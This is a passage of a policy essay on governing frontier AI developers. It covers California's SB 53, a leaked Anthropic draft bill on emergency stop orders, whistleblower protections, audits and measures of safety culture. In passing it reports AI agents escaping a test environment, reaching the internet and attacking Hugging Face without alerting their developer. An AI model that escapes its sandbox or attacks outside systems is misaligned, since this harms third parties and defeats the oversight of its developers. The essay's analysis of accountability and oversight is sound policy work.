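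Anthropic supported SB 53, and several industry groups opposed it. OpenAI also opposed the law but later asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of promoting fear to get complicated rules that start-ups couldn't follow. That charge is hard to sustain against SB 53, because the law's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

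Governments need advice from people who understand frontier models, but few people do. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report, one writer has since joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves don't show that the report is biased, but legislators may struggle to find expert advisers with no past or future in the industry.

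### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico obtained the draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing privately to congressional offices. Companies could pay the outside evaluators who reviewed them, as long as the pay didn't depend on the findings. The controversy was mainly about the government's power to stop a model. Wiblin and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describe these conditions for a stop order:

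- The Commerce Secretary must personally approve a detailed case and take it to one federal court in Washington.
- The model must pose an imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, through a cyberattack, a biological weapon or escape from its developer's control.
- The government must explain how and when the harm would happen, and prove that no milder measure would prevent it.
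- The judge must decide the case afresh, without deferring to the department.
- The order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove the whole case again to renew it.

Wiblin doubts that even a credible 10 percent chance of human extinction in the following year would clearly qualify, because the draft requires a "present or impending" risk. The process would also have been too slow in July, when OpenAI's agents reached the internet within about a day of the restart. An evaluator would have had 72 hours just to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department.

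The draft would also stop states from requiring safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports. Wiblin says this would undo most of the California, New York and Illinois laws. Another clause mentions states' power to halt a dangerous model, but the leaked text doesn't connect that clause to the part that overrides state law. As written, the draft would let states keep this power, though he suspects the drafters meant to remove it. He suggests letting state attorneys general apply to the court as well, so that safety wouldn't depend on one official.

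*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, reproduces a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said the draft turned an existing proposal into legislative language for discussion and left out some of what Anthropic wanted. He said the company still believed Congress should override state safety laws only in return for a very strong national standard. According to Cimino, states would keep their laws on child protection, whistleblowers and liability, and Anthropic would revise the draft to make clearer that states could also set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models.

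According to Wiblin, Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better but blamed its communication. Wiblin thinks the disagreement is about substance, since the promised changes still wouldn't let states halt a model. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* noted that in June the company had wanted states to keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". The draft contradicts that position only if its federal standard isn't strong.

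*Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because it gives officials little power to write detailed rules or shut down a model in an emergency. Bullock also saw improvements, such as better access to information for auditors. He could see a safety-minded reason to keep the emergency power weak, because a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse a stronger power. The government had already banned Anthropic from Pentagon contracts and forced it to suspend its best models for nearly three weeks.

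That risk justifies judicial review, but it doesn't explain why the order should lapse after 45 days or why only one official should be able to request it. Because the states' current laws missed the July break-in, overriding them might do little harm at first, but it would also take away the states' chance to fix them. On 5 November, Baker Botts still described the bill as an early private draft, one of several proposals before Congress.

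### The case for disclosure and fines

A legal duty may produce more than paper compliance, even from people who don't believe in it. Anthropic found its own break-ins only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its records. Its engineers needed a reason to look, but they didn't need new values. Neither company was acting under a reporting law, but a law requiring every developer to report escapes would give the others such a reason more often.

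Publishing a safety plan also gives outsiders something to enforce. If a company announces that it monitors every test but doesn't, California can treat the statement as false and the FTC can investigate it as deceptive. Even a manager who thinks the plan is a waste of time then has a reason to pay for the monitoring. Older industries offer some evidence that rules can work without first changing managers' beliefs. Random inspections cut workplace injuries in California, and laws that only required factories to write plans for reducing toxic chemicals seem to have cut pollution for several years.

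But a fine that OpenAI could pay from 13 minutes of revenue will rarely affect whether it delays a launch. Companies also tend to improve whatever the law measures, so if only harmful incidents count, a developer has little legal reason to investigate harmless escapes that might be early signs of a worse one.

Disclosure can also discourage companies from looking for problems. California's suit against OpenAI cites 80 known incidents, and a rival might conclude that a company with poor monitoring would have had fewer to admit. Arnold and Llerena suggest setting minimum standards for risk assessments, so that developers can't avoid reporting by examining their models less carefully. They also suggest letting companies combine some reports anonymously. A law could set a higher fine for incidents that a victim discovers than for those the developer finds and reports itself. The developer would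 then have saved money by finding and reporting the escape before Hugging Face discovered it, even if nobody at the company had changed their mind about safety.

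## How law and outside pressure could change company culture

Outsiders can't order a company to care about safety, but they can change what happens to employees who act on their concerns. A manager who reports a model's escape only to avoid a larger fine may still think the reporting rule is silly. But the engineer who found the escape sees that reporting it got nobody into trouble, so she may speak up sooner next time. After a few years, new staff might learn the habit of speaking up from her without ever hearing about the fine.

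Whistleblower laws, outside auditors, and pressure from staff and the public could all work this way. By December 2026, each existed only in part.

### Protecting people who speak up

Whistleblower law is meant to get information to someone who can act on it, but it may have more effect inside the company. If an engineer can lawfully take her objection to the attorney general, her manager has a stronger reason to answer it properly. A regulator is also more likely to catch an offence if she is free to report it, and in the example of the two labs, that could deter a lab without a larger fine.

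American law gives most AI employees little protection as whistleblowers. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain that the country has no single whistleblower law. Federal rules for private companies cover specific kinds of wrongdoing, and most state rules protect only people who report illegal acts, but many of the things that worry AI researchers are legal.

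California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. The law protects any employee who reports a violation of it, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. If the company has broken no rule, the law protects only "covered employees", whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The institute finds the limits of that group unclear. An engineer who runs a software download service, like the one OpenAI's agents escaped through, might not qualify.

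SB 53 protects covered employees only if the danger they report meets the law's threshold for a catastrophe. Legislators removed contractors from the protections before the bill passed, according to the California Assembly analysis. When a contractor's mistake connected Anthropic's test environment to the internet, another contractor who noticed and reported the connection would have had no protection under SB 53.

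SB 53 is also meant to make reporting routine. Employers must tell all staff about their rights every year and get them to acknowledge the notice, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern. Officers and directors must receive a summary at least quarterly, although Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes that this doesn't apply to any officer or director accused in a report. These rules make it harder for directors to say they never heard about a problem. But an anonymous channel gives employees little protection if only a few people knew about the problem, because the company can guess who reported it.

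The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and suppliers' staff as well as employees, and in some cases lets them go public, for example when the danger is imminent. However, it doesn't cover dangers that involve no breach of law, and an employee in San Francisco would probably struggle to use it against an American employer.

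The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bipartisan U.S. Senate bill from Republican Chuck Grassley and five colleagues, would create the first federal whistleblower protection specifically for AI workers.

| | SB 53 | EU rules | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees with contracts under Californian law | Employees, contractors and suppliers' staff | Current and former employees and contractors |
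| What they can report | Violations of SB 53; for covered employees, catastrophic risks too | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law involving AI, security gaps that could let someone steal advanced AI, and failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" |
| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues who can investigate | The company, an authority or, in limited cases, the public | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, and colleagues who can act |
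| Remedy | A lawsuit, with legal fees if the employee wins | Remedies under national law; the employer must justify its treatment of the employee | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, damages and legal fees |

Under the US bill, an employee would first file a complaint with the Labor Department. If the department hadn't decided within 180 days, the employee could sue the company in federal court and ask for a jury. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into private arbitration.

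### How the bill would have worked in June

If an OpenAI engineer had disagreed with the decision of 27 June 2026 to let the hacking test continue and had told the authorities, SB 53 would have protected her only if she had good reason to think the company was breaking that law or creating a catastrophic risk. Agents exchanging messages on an internal network might not have seemed like a catastrophic risk at the time.

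The federal bill sets a lower threshold for danger but adds a second condition, a "failure to appropriately respond". Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, want Congress to delete this phrase because it appears in no other federal whistleblower law and the bill doesn't define it. OpenAI could have argued that it did respond, since staff investigated the alert and decided the test could go on. The engineer would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate, but she would still have to argue about her employer's judgement to be protected for questioning it.

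Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a risky product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. The bill would help in such a case because she would have to show only that speaking up was a contributing factor. Gitau and colleagues would go further and presume retaliation whenever a company punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report. An employee who expected to lose her job for other reasons could exploit that presumption by filing a report first, but the company could rebut it with records that predate the report.

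The remedies may also miss most of what an employee stands to lose. Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit terms. Courts haven't settled whether a dismissed whistleblower can recover unvested shares, so Gitau and colleagues want the bill to cover them explicitly. They also want it to protect employees' visa status, because a foreign researcher who loses her job may have to leave the country. They propose fining a company that retaliates up to 1 percent of its worldwide revenue per violation, or up to about $400 million for OpenAI at its latest rate of sales.

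None of this is law yet. Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and the Democratic senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September he tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described the bill as still pending on 5 November. A Utah bill that would have let AI whistleblowers sue failed after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

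### Telling an evaluator instead of an authority

A worried employee may find it easier to talk to a METR researcher working in the same office than to the attorney general. But talking to the researcher would be legally riskier, because neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists independent evaluators among the people she can safely tell.

SB 53 protects reports to another employee with authority to look into the problem. The National Law Review's summary of the law uses the phrase "authorized investigators" instead, which sounds as if it could include an outside evaluator such as METR. The federal bill protects reports to an individual "working for the employer" who can act on them. An evaluator paid by the company might fit that description, but METR took no payment for its Hugging Face investigation. An employee would therefore have a weaker legal argument for reporting to an unpaid evaluator,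 even though that evaluator is more independent. The European directive lets a company appoint an outside body to run its internal reporting channel, and an evaluator in that role would qualify to receive protected reports.

Korbak, who says OpenAI dismissed him over how he talked to METR, would therefore get little help from either American text for those conversations.

Gitau and colleagues point out that the federal bill wouldn't clearly protect someone at an evaluation organisation who reported that a developer had published only its flattering test results, because she isn't the developer's employee or contractor. They propose protecting anyone who has access to an unreleased system under a written agreement. This would cover evaluators who report a developer. To protect a developer's employee who reports a concern to an evaluator, Congress would also have to add evaluators to the bill's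 list of those who can receive protected reports. It could include only evaluators bound by confidentiality, which would partly address companies' concerns about trade secrets.

Gaps like these can take years to close. After the accounting scandal at Enron, Congress protected employees of listed companies who reported fraud. Gitau and colleagues cite a 2010 complaint by two senators that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Congress then extended the law to subsidiaries, and in 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that it also covered contractors' employees.

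### What auditors could find out

Auditors can investigate a company without waiting for an insider to speak up, as whistleblower law must. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine the whole company as well as its models, because a model can cause harm without reaching customers. The auditors would see records of how the company makes decisions and divides up its computing power, and would interview staff.

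Such access could settle several disputes about OpenAI. In 2024, an auditor could have checked whether Leike's team received the computing power it was promised. After July 2026, an auditor could have asked who approved the restart of the hacking tests and what that person knew about the earlier warnings.

Brundage and colleagues rank audits in four levels by how much confidence they provide. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. The second level requires more confidential information and a broader look at the company, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do a third- or fourth-level audit.

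Under one proposal, auditors would review safety culture and governance periodically, because these change slowly, and monitor fast-changing software continuously. A major release or serious accident would prompt an extra review.

Interviews work only if people answer honestly. Suppose 10 percent of a large company's staff have seen a manager brush aside a serious safety objection, and an auditor interviews 20 people at random. If everyone is honest, the auditor has an 88 percent chance of hearing about at least one case. If half the witnesses are too afraid to speak, the chance falls to 64 percent, and if nine in ten are, it falls to 18 percent. Protecting staff who talk to auditors may therefore improve an audit more than a few extra interviews would. Random selection also matters, because a company that chooses the interviewees can pick contented ones.

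An auditor who depends on the company for income may also prefer not to hear about problems. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before taking a job at a company they have audited. They also propose a body that would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. It would be modelled on the organisation that oversees the accountants of American listed companies.

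### Audit laws and embedded evaluators

Illinois's SB 315 will require annual audits. California's SB 813, as first introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits, which would have given them a reason to seek an audit. Another California bill, AB 1405, was designed to make AI auditors register with the state and to let the public report their misconduct, which would give auditors a reason to be honest.

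*June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the draft Great American AI Act in Congress would have required two outside audits a year, with fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking its rules. The maximum daily fine is just under 1 percent of OpenAI's daily revenue in the third quarter. The bill's sponsors later split it up and moved the safety rules into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the FRONTIER Act was waiting for a committee hearing.

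As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own audit duties on frontier developers, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Trahan, a sponsor, was rewriting the bill in November to override only state laws that are less strict. Her version would also require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes.

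Embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with nearly the same access as employees, might learn more about a company's habits than an annual auditor. Over several months, they could notice which warnings people joke about and whether meetings go quiet when somebody proposes a delay. Staff might also ask them about small worries that they would never put in a formal report.

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to admit outside evaluators, and by November OpenAI had an agreement with four organisations. The terms of these agreements matter more than their number. If an evaluator can see everything but needs the company's permission to publish, she can influence managers but can't warn anyone else if they ignore her.

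An evaluator with long-term access to a company can also become less independent as she makes friends there and begins to accept its reasons for hurrying. Evaluators could rotate between developers, but each newcomer would need time to learn how the company works.

### How to measure a culture

Auditors also need to tell whether a company's culture is improving. They could survey staff anonymously, count reports of near misses (failures that could have caused serious harm but didn't), or calculate how often a safety objection changes a launch.

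All three measures are ambiguous. A rise in near-miss reports could mean the company has become more dangerous or its staff more willing to report. If objections often change launches, managers may be listening carefully, or employees may object only when they are sure to win.

The numbers become even less reliable when penalties depend on them. Under what economists call Goodhart's law, a measure stops working well once people have a reason to manipulate it. Suppose two labs each have 100 near misses in a quarter, but staff report 80 at the open lab and 20 at the secretive one. If a regulator charges $100,000 for each reported near miss, the open lab pays $8 million and the secretive one pays $2 million. Either lab could save money by discouraging reports.

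AI developers' logs allow a better test. An auditor could pick 50 attempted escapes by AI models from the logs and check how many an employee had reported. The auditor would expect about 40 reports at a lab where people speak up and 10 at a secretive one, so the more open lab would score better. A company could still cheat by having software file a report on every attempt, whether or not anyone reads it, so the auditor would also have to pick some of the reports and ask what staff did about them.

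An auditor could check whether each objection to a launch reached the person who made the final decision. NASA would have failed this check on the eve of Challenger's last launch. A company couldn't pass just by approving a few easy requests, and managers could still overrule an objection for good reasons without being marked down.

Regulators can also keep safety information away from the people who impose penalties. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA instead of to the aviation regulator, which can fine them. A similar program for AI could collect reports for study, while a separate agency punished companies that hid serious incidents. But confidentiality would need limits, because an auditor who learned that a dangerous test was still running would have to tell someone who could stop it.

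Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could become a box-ticking exercise. They want auditors to choose their own criteria instead of using the company's, and to guard those criteria against gaming. A company that doesn't know whether the next audit will cover alerts, staffing or the treatment of dissent has more reason to attend to all three. However, varying the criteria makes results harder to compare between companies or from year to year.

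### Staff and public pressure

Frontier developers compete for a small number of researchers, and the most sought-after can earn hundreds of millions of dollars. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, describes how these researchers use their scarcity to influence their employers. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must put safety first and embrace regulation to keep the best people. This fits Wiblin's view that companies listen because they fear losing talent.

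More than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition for slower AI development. A public letter can show a worried employee that many colleagues agree with her, which a private conversation with a manager can't. It also makes retaliation harder, because a company can't easily fire hundreds of its researchers.

Curi reports that after some researchers criticised a pro-AI political group, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give it another $25 million. Staff say they also helped persuade the company to work with state legislators. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an independent auditing bill in California.

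OpenAI disputes how much its researchers influenced its change of position, and a spokesperson told Curi that the company's policies ultimately depend on how fast its technology is advancing. Curi's sources also say that executives were adapting to political hostility and safety incidents, and hoped to shape rules they could no longer avoid. Staff pressure, voters and the July break-in all pushed in the same direction, so nobody can tell which of them changed OpenAI's position.

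Wiblin thinks public criticism is especially useful because governments may not have time to pass a law before a crisis. The outcry over Anthropic's draft federal bill partly supports this, since it won promises of some changes. But people can only criticize problems they hear about, and a badly configured test environment, unlike a leaked bill or the dismissal of a well-known researcher, usually doesn't make news until a model escapes from it.

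Politicians can turn public anger into demands for evidence. Representative Pat Ryan complained that OpenAI was "refusing to tell" members of Congress about other incidents, according to Koch and colleagues. Lau and colleagues report that after winning in November, Democrats said they would investigate how AI companies disclose safety failures. From January, they can issue subpoenas, which are harder for companies to refuse than letters.

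Staff don't always push for caution. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees backed Altman against the board in 2023. Elite researchers also hold most of the influence Curi describes, so an on-call engineer or contractor who spots a faulty sandbox may have much less.

### If AI does more of the research

Researchers' influence depends on how much their leaving would delay the company. Suppose a safety step would delay a lab's next model by four weeks, and a group of researchers threatens to quit if the lab skips it. If people do all the research and the group's departure would delay the model by ten weeks, the lab would lose less time by taking the step. If AI does 80 percent of the work and the departures slow only the rest, the delay from losing the group falls to two weeks, and the lab would lose less time by skipping the step and letting the researchers quit.

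Companies, including Anthropic, are working towards having a few people direct AI systems that do the work of many employees. Those few people could become even harder to replace, but a company finds it easier to satisfy or replace 20 people than 2,000. It could also choose them partly for their loyalty.

Whistleblower protection would also be less effective, because fewer people would see what went wrong. AI systems can't yet replace those people as whistleblowers, since none of the agents that attacked Hugging Face alerted OpenAI.

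A law giving auditors the right to enter a company and question its staff would apply even if the company came to need fewer researchers. Employees' power to press for such a law does depend on that need, so they have more of it now than they may have in a few years.
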